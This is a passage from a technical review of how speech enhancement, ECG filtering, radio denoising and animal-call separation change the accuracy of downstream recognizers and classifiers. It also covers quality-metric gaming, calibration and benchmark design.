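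The table shows word accuracy for people and two recognizers, phoneme similarity to the clean speech, and the SCOREQ quality score.

| Audio | People (%) | Parakeet (%) | QuartzNet (%) | Phoneme similarity (%) | SCOREQ (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1 | 97.0 | 94.6 | – | 4.59 |
| Noisy | 85.6 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 1.91 |
| NCSN++M, predictive | 81.2 | 89.8 | 71.2 | 82.7 | 2.80 |
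| SE-Mamba, predictive | 77.7 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 79.1 | 3.07 |
| StoRM, hybrid | 76.7 | 85.6 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 3.17 |
| SB-SGMSE+, hybrid | 76.1 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 76.6 | 3.04 |
| SGMSE+, generative | 69.0 | 73.4 | 59.7 | 70.0 | 3.46 |

All five enhancers raised the SCOREQ quality score and lowered human accuracy. SGMSE+ had the highest score, but people made the most errors on its output (31.0%, compared with 14.4% on the noisy recordings). Of the five enhancers, NCSN++M had the lowest score and the highest human accuracy.

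Each human figure comes from only 60 transcripts, so the differences of about a point between SE-Mamba, StoRM and SB-SGMSE+ mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain the 16.6 points that SGMSE+ lost. All five enhancers were also trained on a different dataset, VoiceBank-DEMAND, so distribution shift may have caused part of the damage.

SCOREQ predicts listeners' ratings, and Saijo and colleagues note that listeners hardly lower their ratings for a wrong word if the speech sounds natural. *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025) reports ratings from the 2025 URGENT challenge in English, German, Chinese and Japanese. Listeners preferred the hybrid and generative systems to the predictive ones in all four languages. In Japanese, the hybrid and generative systems averaged 3.03 and the predictive ones 2.91, even though several of the leading hybrid and generative entries had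 lowered recognition accuracy in that language.

Quality scores do give some indication of content errors when noise is the only problem. *Are These Even Words?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2025) compared a quality score called DistillMOS with phoneme errors. The correlation was 0.77 on ordinary noisy speech but only 0.31 on speech that a generative model produced from silent videos of people talking. When ten people transcribed speech from several such models, the correlation between DistillMOS and their word errors was 0.01. DistillMOS also gave high scores to fluent gibberish from a diffusion model. Noise lowers both quality and intelligibility in an ordinary recording, so one predicts the other, but a generative model's output sounds clean whether or not the words are right.

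*Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement* (Yamauchi, Murata and Seki, 2026) describes a recording in which Genhancer, an enhancer that generates audio tokens, filled the pauses with meaningless sounds. The enhanced recording still had a UTMOS score of 4.01. Across the whole EARS-WHAM collection, DNSMOS predicted word accuracy better when it was computed on the noisy input (rank correlation 0.55) than on the enhanced speech (0.32). UTMOS showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.42 on the input and 0.61 on the enhanced speech.

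### Optimizing a quality score

A quality score becomes less reliable once somebody trains an enhancer to raise it. In *The PESQetarian*, De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained a network to maximize PESQ. Its output scored 3.82 on VoiceBank-DEMAND, compared with 1.97 for the noisy speech, but ten audio experts rated it below the noisy recordings, probably because of high-pitched artifacts. The words stayed mostly intact, as a recognizer's WER rose only from 8.3% to 8.5%. SGMSE+ had the opposite result, making the speech sound better but the words less accurate.

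They also raised the average PESQ score from 1.97 to 3.46 by replacing the first sample of each noisy file with the value 666, which produces a very loud click. The click disrupts the step in which PESQ matches the loudness of the noisy and clean signals. A metric can therefore fail in this way even when it has the clean original as a reference.

Close, Hain and Goetze (2024), in *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*, trained an enhancer only to raise the output of a network that predicts listeners' ratings. The predictor scored clean speech at 0.67 and the enhancer's output at 0.88, although that output was meaningless sound with an SI-SDR of −29.7 dB. Giving a tenth of the weight in the training loss to a comparison with clean speech prevented this and raised SI-SDR to 17.7 dB, but the first half second of the output still contained a false, speech-like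 sound. They also report that the entry with the best DNSMOS score in the 2023 CHiME-7 competition came last among those that went on to a listening test.

Optimizing several scores at once might seem safer, because one signal would have to do well on networks with different designs and training data. Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, tested this in September 2026 on seven systems from that year's URGENT challenge. They left the enhancers unchanged and added a signal z to each enhanced recording ŝ, choosing z to minimize

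$$(1-\lambda)\,D(\hat s+z,\ \hat s)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} q_m(\hat s+z)$$

Here D measures how much the recording changes, q₁ to q₄ are the scores from DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and SCOREQ, and λ sets the weight on the scores. All four scores rose for all seven systems. For the entry baird, with λ = 0.05, the NISQA score rose from 3.11 to 5.10, which is above the highest rating a listener can give. Its DistillMOS score, which was not in the formula, went from 3.28 to 3.26.

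Eleven listeners then rated versions of ten recordings side by side on a scale from 0 to 100. The strongest optimization changed the average rating by −1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0 to +2.6. A non-significant difference does not prove that nothing changed, so the researchers also calculated how large a change the data could rule out. For the three optimized versions, they could rule out changes larger than 1.8, 2.2 and 4.3 points in either direction. The two original systems differed by 8.5 points, so the test could detect a real difference. The calculation accounts for variation between listeners but not between recordings, of which there were only ten.

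On the challenge's leaderboard, the optimization would have moved the organizers' baseline system from 13th to 6th place, high enough to qualify for the final listening test. Ochiai and colleagues recommend against evaluating an enhancer with a score used to optimize it, and recommend that organizers keep their choice of scores secret. They also describe a team in another 2026 competition that raised its entry's DNSMOS from 2.83 to 4.18 while the measures of the actual task stayed the same.

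In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) searched for distortions that make a signal worse while its UTMOS score stays high. They started from 30 clean recordings and used PESQ as a stand-in for listeners. Random noise lowered both scores, as it should, but a directed search found distortions that lowered PESQ and left UTMOS almost unchanged. Such distortions are unlikely to arise by accident, but training an enhancer to raise UTMOS is also a directed search and may find similar weaknesses.

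### Using a recognizer to judge enhancement

Word error rate measures content directly, so many researchers judge enhancers by running a recognizer on the output. The table above shows how much the result depends on the recognizer. All five enhancers improved QuartzNet's accuracy, which is the opposite of the human result. Parakeet's accuracy ranked all seven conditions in the same order as human accuracy did. Its accuracy on individual recordings also correlated more strongly with human accuracy (0.81, versus 0.74 for QuartzNet). This is probably because Parakeet, like people, handles noise better than artifacts.

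But Parakeet also recognizes noisy speech better than people do, so its WER understates how much the noise affects listeners. Noise lowered human accuracy by 9.5 points and Parakeet's by only 2.0. A recognizer that has learned the patterns of the language well can fill in a word that a listener cannot make out, so a low WER does not mean the speech is clear. This matters if a doctor later has to check the transcript against the recording.

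In De Oliveira and colleagues' table, Parakeet and the two large versions of Whisper outperformed the human listeners in all conditions. The researchers state that this was true of Whisper as a whole, but two small versions reached 68.7% and 64.4% on SGMSE+'s output, compared with 69.0% for people.

A weaker recognizer can sometimes give a better indication of how poor the speech is. In the study of speech generated from silent videos, the researchers transcribed the audio and used GPT-2, a language model, to compute how improbable each transcript was as English text. This measure correlated with people's word errors at 0.59 when QuartzNet made the transcripts and 0.50 when Parakeet did. Parakeet tends to produce sensible sentences even from poor speech, so its transcripts look more plausible than they should. The method can detect gibberish but not a plausible wrong word, since "she can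 swallow" is as good a sentence as "she can't swallow".

Scores computed from the signal can improve when recognition gets worse, and they can be very low even when recognition is perfect. Mawalim, Okada and Unoki (2024), in *Are Recent Deep Learning-Based Speech Enhancement Methods Ready to Confront Real-World Noisy Environments?*, tested three enhancers on simulated hearing-aid recordings with two or three interfering sounds. At signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 7.5 dB, DeepFilterNet3 raised PESQ from 1.78 to 1.94 and STOI from 0.77 to 0.79, but Whisper's WER rose from 27.2% to 43.4%. After the researchers retrained this enhancer on similar recordings, Whisper transcribed 53 of 2,500 scenes perfectly even though their STOI was close to zero. A small delay in the output could explain this, because STOI compares the output with the clean speech moment by moment.

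### Text normalization and clipping

The way researchers calculate WER can also change which enhancer looks best. Using 676 recordings from EARS-WHAM, de Oliveira and colleagues compared their usual procedure with one that keeps punctuation, so that "fever" and "fever," count as different words. QuartzNet and wav2vec2, which produce no punctuation, lost about ten points of accuracy. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the recordings, the loss differed enough between enhancers to change their order in 18.6% of the samples for QuartzNet and 16.6% for wav2vec2.

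When a data set has no transcripts, researchers often use the recognizer's own transcript of the clean speech as the reference, as Mawalim and colleagues did. This raised measured accuracy by about two points in the EARS-WHAM test, because errors the recognizer makes on both versions of the speech no longer count. It also changed the ranking of the enhancers in 16.9% of the samples for QuartzNet and 18.9% for wav2vec2.

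Clipping negative accuracies to zero limits the effect of Whisper's repetition loops. If nine recordings have an accuracy of 90% and the tenth has −2061%, the average is −125% without clipping and 81% with it. For an English-only version of Whisper, clipping raised the correlation with human accuracy across the seven conditions from 0.50 to 0.99. But a blank transcript and a page of invented text both score zero after clipping, so a study that clips should also report how many transcripts it clipped.

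### Confidence and calibration

A recognizer's confidence in a word is the probability it assigns to that word. It is well calibrated if the words with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the words into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

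where n_m is the number of words in group m and N is the total. Suppose a recognizer assigns 95% confidence to 60 words, of which 54 (90%) are correct, and 70% confidence to another 40, of which 24 (60%) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07, so the confidence is seven points too high on average.

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, measured overconfidence in a medium-sized English version of Whisper. They added speech-like noise at 29 levels to 400 sentences and examined the tokens (words or pieces of words) that Whisper output.

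| SNR (dB) | ECE | Tokens that were wrong with high confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 0.041 | 5.0 |
| −5 to 0 | 0.038 | 5.1 |
| −10 to −5 | 0.057 | 8.1 |
| −15 to −10 | 0.112 | 12.7 |
| −18 to −15 | 0.240 | 22.4 |

Whisper's WER rose quickly below 0 dB, but its calibration did not get much worse until about −5 to −10 dB. In moderate noise, its confidence fell roughly in line with its accuracy. In the loudest noise, more than a fifth of all tokens were wrong but had high confidence (at least 70%). The researchers had already removed obvious hallucinations, so the share in Whisper's full output may be higher.

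They then trained a small network to find tokens whose confidence was too high and lower it by temperature scaling, which divides the recognizer's internal scores by a number T greater than 1. If two candidate words have confidences of 90% and 10%, the odds are 9 to 1. Setting T to 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, which lowers the top word's confidence to 75% without changing which word is chosen. Between −18 and −5 dB, this reduced ECE from 0.086 to 0.036. Between −5 and 0 dB, where calibration had been good, ECE doubled to 0.076. Although the method makes confidence match accuracy better on average, it does little to locate errors, because the adjusted values separate right tokens from wrong ones about as poorly as before.

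No published study appears to have compared a recognizer's calibration on the same recordings before and after enhancement. There is a theoretical reason to expect generative enhancement to make calibration worse. In the earlier example, the hum left odds of 2 to 1 in favour of "can" over "can't", so a well-calibrated recognizer outputs "can" with 67% confidence and is right 67% of the time. An ideal generative enhancer produces a clear version of one of the two words, and 44% of the time it is the wrong word. A recognizer that has 96% confidence in clear speech will then have 96% confidence in the enhanced word but be right 56% of the time.

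The nearest evidence comes from Yamauchi and colleagues, who found that Whisper's average confidence on Genhancer's output had a rank correlation of 0.77 with word accuracy, so its confidence was still useful after generative enhancement. But a rank correlation doesn't measure calibration, and it would be the same if every confidence value were 20 points too high. Ranking also fails in individual cases, as it did for Parakeet on CHiME-4.

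Calibration matters most where software acts on a fixed threshold. *SURE-Voice* (2026), for instance, averages the probabilities of Whisper's tokens to decide whether a recording contains enough clear speech for a language model to answer, and rejects the recording if the average is too low. If a developer added an enhancer before this check, a threshold chosen on raw audio might accept recordings it used to reject, so the developer would have to choose a new threshold using enhanced audio with known transcripts.

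### Detecting unusual inputs

Some systems include a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data for a person to check. An enhancer in front of the detector can make such inputs look ordinary. Suppose ordinary signals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the noise has the same spread, and the detector flags anything further than 3 from 0. The denoiser with the lowest expected squared error then halves every input, so an unusual input of 5 becomes 2.5 and the detector does not flag it.

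In this example, halving the detector's threshold too could repair it, because halving a number loses no information. Adjusting the threshold would not work with a generative enhancer that replaces an unusual sound with typical speech.

Direct tests of this effect on speech also seem to be missing, but researchers have described it for images. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) warns that a diffusion model trained on familiar pictures tends to shift the features of unfamiliar ones towards the familiar, which can make an unusual input look ordinary. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) makes the related point that, with repeated denoising, the classification in effect depends on how the denoiser fills in the picture. Its method therefore uses a single denoising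 step and runs a separate detector in parallel. For audio, the equivalent precaution is to give the detector the unprocessed recording.

### Checks that can catch changed words

Phoneme similarity, which requires the clean original, is 1 minus the number of phoneme edits divided by the length of the clean sequence. If "can't", counted as four phonemes, loses its "t", the similarity is 75% for the word but 97.5% for a sentence of 40 phonemes. A high score for a sentence can therefore hide a reversed meaning, so the individual edits are more useful to look at.

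On EARS-WHAM, this measure put the five enhancers in almost the same order as people did, swapping only StoRM and SB-SGMSE+, which were nearly tied in the human results. But it rated all five above the noisy speech, which people understood best. The measure can therefore help to choose between enhancers, but not to decide whether to use one.

*ArtiFree* (2025) measures the distance between wav2vec representations of the clean and enhanced speech. After labelling files by ear, the researchers found that this distance captured inserted, substituted and deleted phonemes better than the other measures they tried. It correlated only moderately with the quality score PESQ (−0.61), which suggests that it adds information PESQ lacks.

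Real recordings have no clean original to check against, but one can transcribe both the raw and the enhanced version and compare the texts. If one transcript has "can't" and the other has "can", somebody should listen to that passage. Agreement does not prove that a word is correct, because noise can lead the recognizer to the same wrong word in both versions. Numbers, negations and drug names are worth checking even where the transcripts agree, since most of them have a plausible substitute.

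For enhancers that generate tokens, the enhancer's own probabilities offer another check. Yamauchi and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the tokens that Genhancer chose:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(\hat x_t \mid y)$$

Here x̂_t is the token chosen at step t, T is now the number of steps, and y is the noisy recording. A low S means several sounds were plausible given the recording. S had a rank correlation of 0.73 with word accuracy, slightly below that of Whisper's confidence, but it correlated much better than Whisper's confidence did with most measures of the sound and the voice. The recording with meaningless sounds in the pauses had a lower S than about 80% of the files but an above-average UTMOS score.

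Several of these checks require the original recording. The original is also better for human review, since listeners in the EARS-WHAM test understood the noisy speech better than any enhanced version. An hour of uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples per second takes about 115 megabytes. The application should save the recording before any front-end processes it, with the operating system's noise suppression turned off where the device allows.

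## Heart, radio and environmental-sound classifiers

Heart monitors, radio receivers and wildlife recorders often pass their signals to classifiers. These classifiers have no language model to fill in a likely word when evidence is missing, but an enhancement front-end can still remove the detail that separates one label from another. Researchers have tested this far less often than for speech, and many measure only how closely the cleaned signal matches the original.

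### What a random split hides

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltage between electrodes on the skin. Suppose a data set has 100 short ECG recordings from each of 20 patients, ten of whom have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. If a researcher picks 80% of the recordings at random for training, every patient will almost certainly appear in both the training and the test data. A classifier could then learn to recognize individual patients instead of the disease. It would score 100% on the test data but do no better than chance on new patients.

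Randomly splitting radio signals likewise puts the same receivers in both the training and test sets, and randomly splitting forest recordings puts the same microphones and insects in both. Boussard, Teng and colleagues (2026) warn in *2-Dimensional spectral gating for denoising bioacoustics recordings* that models of animal sounds can learn the background noise instead of the calls.

This overlap, known as leakage, can bias a test of a denoiser in either direction. If the denoiser was trained on the same noise recordings that appear in the test, it performs better in the test than it would in use. If the classifier was trained on noise from the same device, it looks robust, and the denoiser seems unnecessary.

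*Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* (2025) randomly split 9,905 ECGs in a ratio of 4 to 1 and trained a classifier to separate atrial fibrillation from normal rhythm. The classifier's accuracy fell with recording quality. The split did not separate hospitals or devices, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform at an unfamiliar clinic. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) used a stricter design, training and testing on different collections in four combinations. Its classifier lost little accuracy when the researchers added drift, mains hum or muscle noise at 10 dB.

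### Noise in heart recordings

An ECG classifier receives one or more voltage traces, often sampled 125 to 500 times per second. A normal heartbeat appears as a small P wave, a sharp spike called the QRS complex, and a broader T wave. *Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources* (2025) lists four common disturbances: slow drift of the baseline, hum from power lines, muscle activity such as shivering, and sudden shifts when the body moves, called motion artifacts. Standard filters remove drift, hum and mild muscle noise, but they cannot remove motion artifacts or strong muscle noise.

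*DeepArrhythmia* (2026) measured how noise affects the classification of single heartbeats. The test used 400 ten-second segments, containing 5,374 beats, from MIT-BIH, a standard collection of labelled ECGs. Added drift had almost no effect at signal-to-noise ratios down to 6 dB. Gaussian noise had no significant effect down to 12 dB, but at 6 dB it reduced accuracy, mainly on abnormal beats.

Accuracy averaged over all beats can hide such a loss. If 90% of beats are normal and accuracy on the abnormal ones falls from 90% to 70%, overall accuracy falls by only two points. The noise in this test was also much simpler than the noise from an electrode moving on a walking patient.

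### A denoiser before a defibrillator's classifier

The clearest ECG test of a front-end before a frozen classifier involves automated defibrillators, which determine whether a patient in cardiac arrest needs an electric shock. Chest compressions disturb the ECG so badly that rescuers must stop for 8 to 20 seconds while the device analyses the rhythm, and each pause interrupts blood flow.

Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal Prior to AED Shock*, trained a predictive denoiser to remove the noise from chest compressions. They placed it before an unmodified, FDA-approved classifier from the manufacturer Defibtech. They took the noise from recordings of real cardiac arrests in which the heart had almost no electrical activity, so the recordings contained little else.

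The researchers mixed this noise with clean ECGs at −3 dB. None of the 464 test patients were in the training set, and each of the ten test rounds used compression recordings that had been left out of the denoiser's training. The classifier detected ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that needs a shock, in all 41 clean recordings with that rhythm. It detected 71.95% of cases when compression noise was added and 94.09% after denoising.

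This gain is much larger than most front-ends achieved with Whisper, because the classifier handled the noise badly and the denoiser had trained on the same kind of noise at exactly the same level. Both factors also affect how much enhancement helps speech recognition.

Lim and colleagues then added a second step, in which another denoiser processes the signal again. This denoiser is trained on 80% shockable rhythms if the classifier advised a shock, and on 80% non-shockable rhythms if it did not. The classifier then classifies the new output, and the system gives no decision if the two results differ.

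Detection of fibrillation rose to 97.51% among the segments with a decision, but the system gave no decision for 6.65% of fibrillation segments. Of all fibrillation segments, it correctly advised a shock for about 91%, fewer than with the first denoiser alone, and wrongly advised against one for only about 2%, compared with 6%. This change is worthwhile if the device can quickly analyse the next segment. When the researchers always used the second verdict instead, detection was 94.63%, so the second denoiser corrected hardly more errors than it introduced.

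The training data contained no ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can also need a shock. The classifier still detected 94.58% of these cases among the segments where it made a decision, or about 84% of all such cases, compared with 68.55% without denoising. The denoiser therefore did not need examples of this rhythm in its training data.

Real compressions vary more than those in this test. In a study of 890 real cardiac arrests cited by Lim and colleagues, a commercial system called cprINSIGHT reached a decision without a pause in 70% of analyses. Lim and colleagues' system did so in 96% of simulated cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the 96% would probably be lower in real use. Defibtech also took part in the research. The 41 recordings of fibrillation are a small sample, even when each is mixed with noise many times.

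### How a drift filter moves the ST segment

An ordinary filter can also create a false sign of disease. Drift makes it hard to measure the height of the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, so electrocardiographs apply a high-pass filter, which removes slow changes. If the segment is more than 0.1 millivolts too high in two adjacent leads and the patient has lasting chest pain, doctors may have to reopen a blocked artery urgently.

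In *High-Bandpass Filters in Electrocardiography*, Buendía-Fuentes, Arnau-Vives and colleagues (2012) recorded ECGs from 45 patients without symptoms, using twelve combinations of filter and recording mode. With a 0.5 Hz high-pass filter in real time, the ST segment shifted by a clinically significant amount in 42 patients. In the leads with the largest change, the average shift was 3 mm on paper, or 0.3 millivolts at the usual scale. A 0.05 Hz filter caused no such shifts.

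The simplest high-pass filter subtracts a running average of the recent signal. The average has a time constant τ = 1/(2πf_c), where f_c is the cut-off frequency. After a pulse of height A and duration w, the output therefore starts at the level

$$\Delta = -A\left(1-e^{-w/\tau}\right)$$

instead of at zero. Suppose the QRS complex ends in a deep downward wave of −1.5 millivolts that lasts 0.04 seconds. With a cut-off of 0.5 Hz, τ is 0.32 seconds and Δ is +0.18 millivolts, which exceeds the 0.1 millivolt limit in a healthy heart. With a cut-off of 0.05 Hz, Δ is only 0.02 millivolts.

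Real waves are not rectangular, but the direction of the ST shift agrees with the recordings. Buendía-Fuentes and colleagues found raised ST segments mainly in leads with a dominant downward wave and lowered segments in leads with a dominant upward wave.

They explain that the filter changes the ECG's shape by shifting its component waves by different amounts of time. At 55 beats per minute, these waves have frequencies of about 0.9 Hz, 1.8 Hz and higher multiples. The filter shifts each wave forward by an angle of arctan(f_c/f), where f_c is the cut-off frequency and f is the wave's frequency. At a cut-off of 0.5 Hz, the 0.9 Hz wave moves by 29 degrees, or 90 milliseconds, and the 1.8 Hz wave by only 24 milliseconds, so the waves no longer add up to the original shape.

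If the device has stored the recording, it can run the filter forwards and then backwards, which cancels the shifts. The same 0.5 Hz setting caused no ST changes when applied this way. A live display cannot do this because the backward pass needs samples that have not yet been recorded. A classifier trained on stored ECGs may therefore receive displaced ST segments from a live monitor, even if both devices list the same filter setting. The study used a single model of electrocardiograph, so the size of the shift will differ on other models.

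Lenis, Pilia and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Baseline Wander Removal Techniques considering the Preservation of ST Changes*, tested five methods of removing drift on 5.5 million simulated signals for which they knew the true ST level. Every method altered the ST segment to some extent, but all gave better results than leaving the drift in place. The best method, which used wavelets, had a median ST error of zero and an interquartile range of 0.042 millivolts. A change of 0.05 millivolts can matter for a diagnosis, so even this method could affect some borderline cases. The paper also shows a filter making a real ST depression smaller, so filtering can hide signs of disease as well as create false ones.

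### Abnormal beats and generative denoisers

Waveform scores are no more reliable a guide to recognition for ECGs than for speech. Breeding-Allison and Walleser (2026), in *Enhancing AI-Based ECG Delineation with Deep Learning Denoising Techniques*, compared their own neural denoiser with nine standard filters on 5,000 ECG segments from dogs. They then had a model mark each wave and label it normal or abnormal. On clean recordings, the engzeemod2012 filter changed the waveform about a third as much as the neural denoiser, measured by squared error, but it caused 65 marking and labelling errors per segment, compared with 19 for the neural denoiser.

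With four kinds of added noise, the neural denoiser left an average of 43 errors per segment and the best filter left 47. Breeding-Allison and Walleser, of Mars Petcare, give the error count without denoising for only one example. It had 187 errors when noisy, 110 after the neural denoiser and 306 after another filter, elgendi2010. The averages therefore can't show whether the neural denoiser usually beats leaving the recording alone.

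Some systems reject poor recordings instead of cleaning them, and this can go wrong in a similar way. *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (2026) tested a model that labels ECGs as clean or noisy. It labelled 98.2% of normal recordings as clean, but only 76.9% of recordings with abnormal rhythms. Some of the rejected recordings may have been noisy, but the model tended to fail on unusual beat shapes. A device that discards the recordings such a model rejects could lose abnormal rhythms that a cardiologist needs to see.

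A generative denoiser could replace an abnormal beat with a normal one. Suppose 1 beat in 50 is abnormal, and a particular noisy signal is ten times more likely to arise from an abnormal beat than from a normal one. The odds are then 49 to 10 in favour of a normal beat, so an ideal generative denoiser would draw a normal beat 83% of the time, and the result would look like a clean, healthy ECG.

Common evaluations would not reveal whether a denoiser makes abnormal beats look normal. *Analysis of Autonomic Regulation in Cancer Survivors During Daily Physical Activity* (2026) notes that researchers typically test deep-learning ECG denoisers, including adversarial ones, on controlled or simulated noise. *From wrist to heart*, a review of wearable ECG devices, reports that most studies of preprocessing give signal measures instead of clinical outcomes. It cites a denoiser that raised heartbeat-detection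 accuracy on armband recordings from 61.16% to 91.86%. A denoiser could achieve that gain and still make every beat look normal.

A direct test would take beats that cardiologists have labelled abnormal, add real motion noise, and count how many a classifier labels normal before and after denoising. In one related example from the defibrillator study, a predictive denoiser suppressed the fibrillation, and the classifier advised no shock.

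### Radio signals

A radio receiver may need to identify a signal's modulation, the scheme by which the transmitter encodes bits in the wave. The classifier receives two numbers per sample, called I and Q, which one can treat as a point in a plane or as a complex number. The signal model resembles the one for a room:

$$y(t) = e^{j(2\pi\Delta f\,t+\varphi)}\sum_k h(k)\,s(t-k) + n(t)$$

Here h describes the copies of the signal that arrive by different paths. They can cancel one another, and the signal fades as they change. The first factor rotates the points because the receiver's frequency differs from the transmitter's by a small amount, Δf. An offset of 100 Hz rotates them by 36 degrees every millisecond.

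Noise hides small differences between similar modulation schemes. The 16-QAM scheme uses a grid of 16 points, and 64-QAM uses 64. At an average power of 1, neighbouring points are 0.63 apart in the first grid and 0.31 in the second. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.22 in each direction, enough to blur the finer grid. A denoiser that pulled the blurred points towards a grid of 16 would make a 64-QAM signal look like 16-QAM, leading to the wrong label. *BR-FiLM* (2026) gives a similar reason for avoiding denoising before classification: it can remove fine differences in phase and amplitude.

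Current classifiers still do poorly in strong noise. *MCANet* (2025) reports that at −2 dB its errors were mostly confusions between modulation schemes of the same family, and they nearly disappeared at 10 dB. In the BR-FiLM tests, the established classifier MCLDNN reached 61.79% accuracy overall and 37.12% at low signal-to-noise ratios. A network that adapts to the noise level without cleaning the signal reached 67.74% and 46.44%. But the researchers gave this network the true signal-to-noise ratio, which a real receiver would have to estimate.

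Suman and Qu (2026), in *Cross-Validated Cross-Channel Self-Attention and Denoising for Automatic Modulation Classification*, built denoising into the classifier itself. They use garrote thresholding, which in its standard form changes a value v to

$$g(v) = \begin{cases} v-\lambda^2/v & \text{if } |v|>\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold λ of 1, a value of 0.5 becomes 0, while a value of 4 falls only to 3.75. The threshold therefore removes weak values, which are more likely to be noise, and barely changes strong ones. Between −8 and +2 dB, the model's accuracy was 2.3% higher than MCLDNN's, and 3% and 14% higher than two other classifiers'.

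This is weaker evidence about front-ends than the speech studies provide, because Suman and Qu compared whole networks with different designs. A direct test would put a separate denoiser before one frozen classifier. Suman and Qu also drew their training and test signals from a single data set, balanced across 24 modulation types and 26 noise levels. Each type and level therefore counts equally in the average, but the test includes no signals from an unfamiliar receiver.

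*AI/ML-Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2025) found that models trained on strong signals did best on strong signals, while models trained on a mixture of noise levels did best overall.

### Animal calls

A microphone in a forest picks up distant calls, wind and several animals at once. Researchers often denoise recordings to hear or measure a call, so the effect of denoising on classifiers has received less attention. Boussard and colleagues, for instance, improved a common noise filter for starling recordings but say they have not yet tested its effect on detection or classification.

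At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, filtering may also have moved the waveforms further from the clean song. The filtered recordings had an average SI-SDR of 11.94 dB, while the unfiltered ones would score about 15 dB if the ratio applies to the whole recording.

*Training Set Synthesis for Bioacoustic Denoising* (2026) measured classification of ultrasonic mouse calls using macro-F1, which balances missed and false detections for each type of call and then averages over the types. A classifier scored 57% when trained on the original recordings, 60% when trained on the output of a conventional denoiser, and 61% when trained on the output of the paper's neural denoiser. The test recordings were new to both the denoiser and the classifier, which limits leakage.

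Most of the gain therefore came from denoising itself, and the choice of denoiser added little. The classifier's built-in denoising was active in every condition, so even the original recordings received some denoising. The result is consistent with Turgeman and Tirer's finite-sample theorem, under which processing helps a classifier learning from limited data. It does not show how denoising would affect a frozen classifier.

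Generative separation can alter the calls it extracts. *CallCleaner* (Xie, Beguš and Alper, 2026) tested SAM-Audio on 47 clean animal calls, each mixed with field noise at four levels. With only the text prompt "animal sound", SAM-Audio returned the wrong part of the recording for 15% to 23% of the mixtures. Marking when the animal called reduced severe failures from 38 to 11 of 188 mixtures. Even then, SAM-Audio shifted the pitch of tonal calls by more than half a semitone, or about 3%, in 22% of mixtures. A classifier that relies on pitch could then mislabel the call.

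Xie and colleagues also trained a small predictive model, CallCleaner, to imitate SAM-Audio's output. It removed about as much noise around the calls as SAM-Audio did, but shifted the pitch in only 3% of mixtures. They did not test classification. Of the 47 test calls, 18 come from a public collection that may have been in SAM-Audio's training data. CallCleaner removed more noise than an earlier animal-sound denoiser on 26 of the other 29 calls, so the possible overlap probably does not explain its advantage over that denoiser.

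### Damage to sound and image together

Some classifiers of everyday sounds also use video, which could help when the sound is poor, but rain or a crowd often disturbs the microphone and the camera at once. In *AVROBUSTBENCH*, Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with 15 paired audio and video disturbances at five levels of severity. For example, they added the sound of heavy rain to the audio and drew raindrops on the picture.

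When both sound and picture were damaged at the highest severity, the accuracy of a frozen classifier called CAV-MAE fell from 65.5% to 35.5% on VGGSound, a collection of short clips in 309 classes. Damaging only the sound lowered accuracy by 15.0 percentage points, and damaging only the picture lowered it by 9.5. On Kinetics-Sounds, which has 32 classes, the separate losses were 7.1 and 12.6 points, and the joint loss was again 30.0. Testing each input separately therefore underestimates the risk, because when both are damaged, neither is intact to compensate for the other.

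Accuracy also depended on the type of damage. On VGGSound, it was 50.2% with wind, 29.9% with rain and 17.3% with heavy compression. Maharana and colleagues remark that other models failed on compressed clips that people could still see and hear clearly.

They also tried test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts some of its parameters to the incoming, unlabelled data. The table shows accuracy at the highest severity.

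| Method | VGGSound, sound damaged (%) | VGGSound, both damaged (%) | Kinetics-Sounds, both damaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.5 | 35.5 | 58.2 |
| TENT | 28.9 | 19.1 | 58.3 |
| SuMi | 50.2 | 35.6 | 60.9 |
| READ | 53.3 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| EATA | – | 43.0 | 61.2 |
| AV2C | 54.8 | 44.1 | 62.3 |

AV2C, the researchers' own method, recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy on VGGSound and about a seventh on Kinetics-Sounds. TENT, which makes a model's predictions more confident whether or not they are right, nearly halved accuracy on VGGSound. It reduced accuracy from 20.4% to 1.0% with Gaussian noise.

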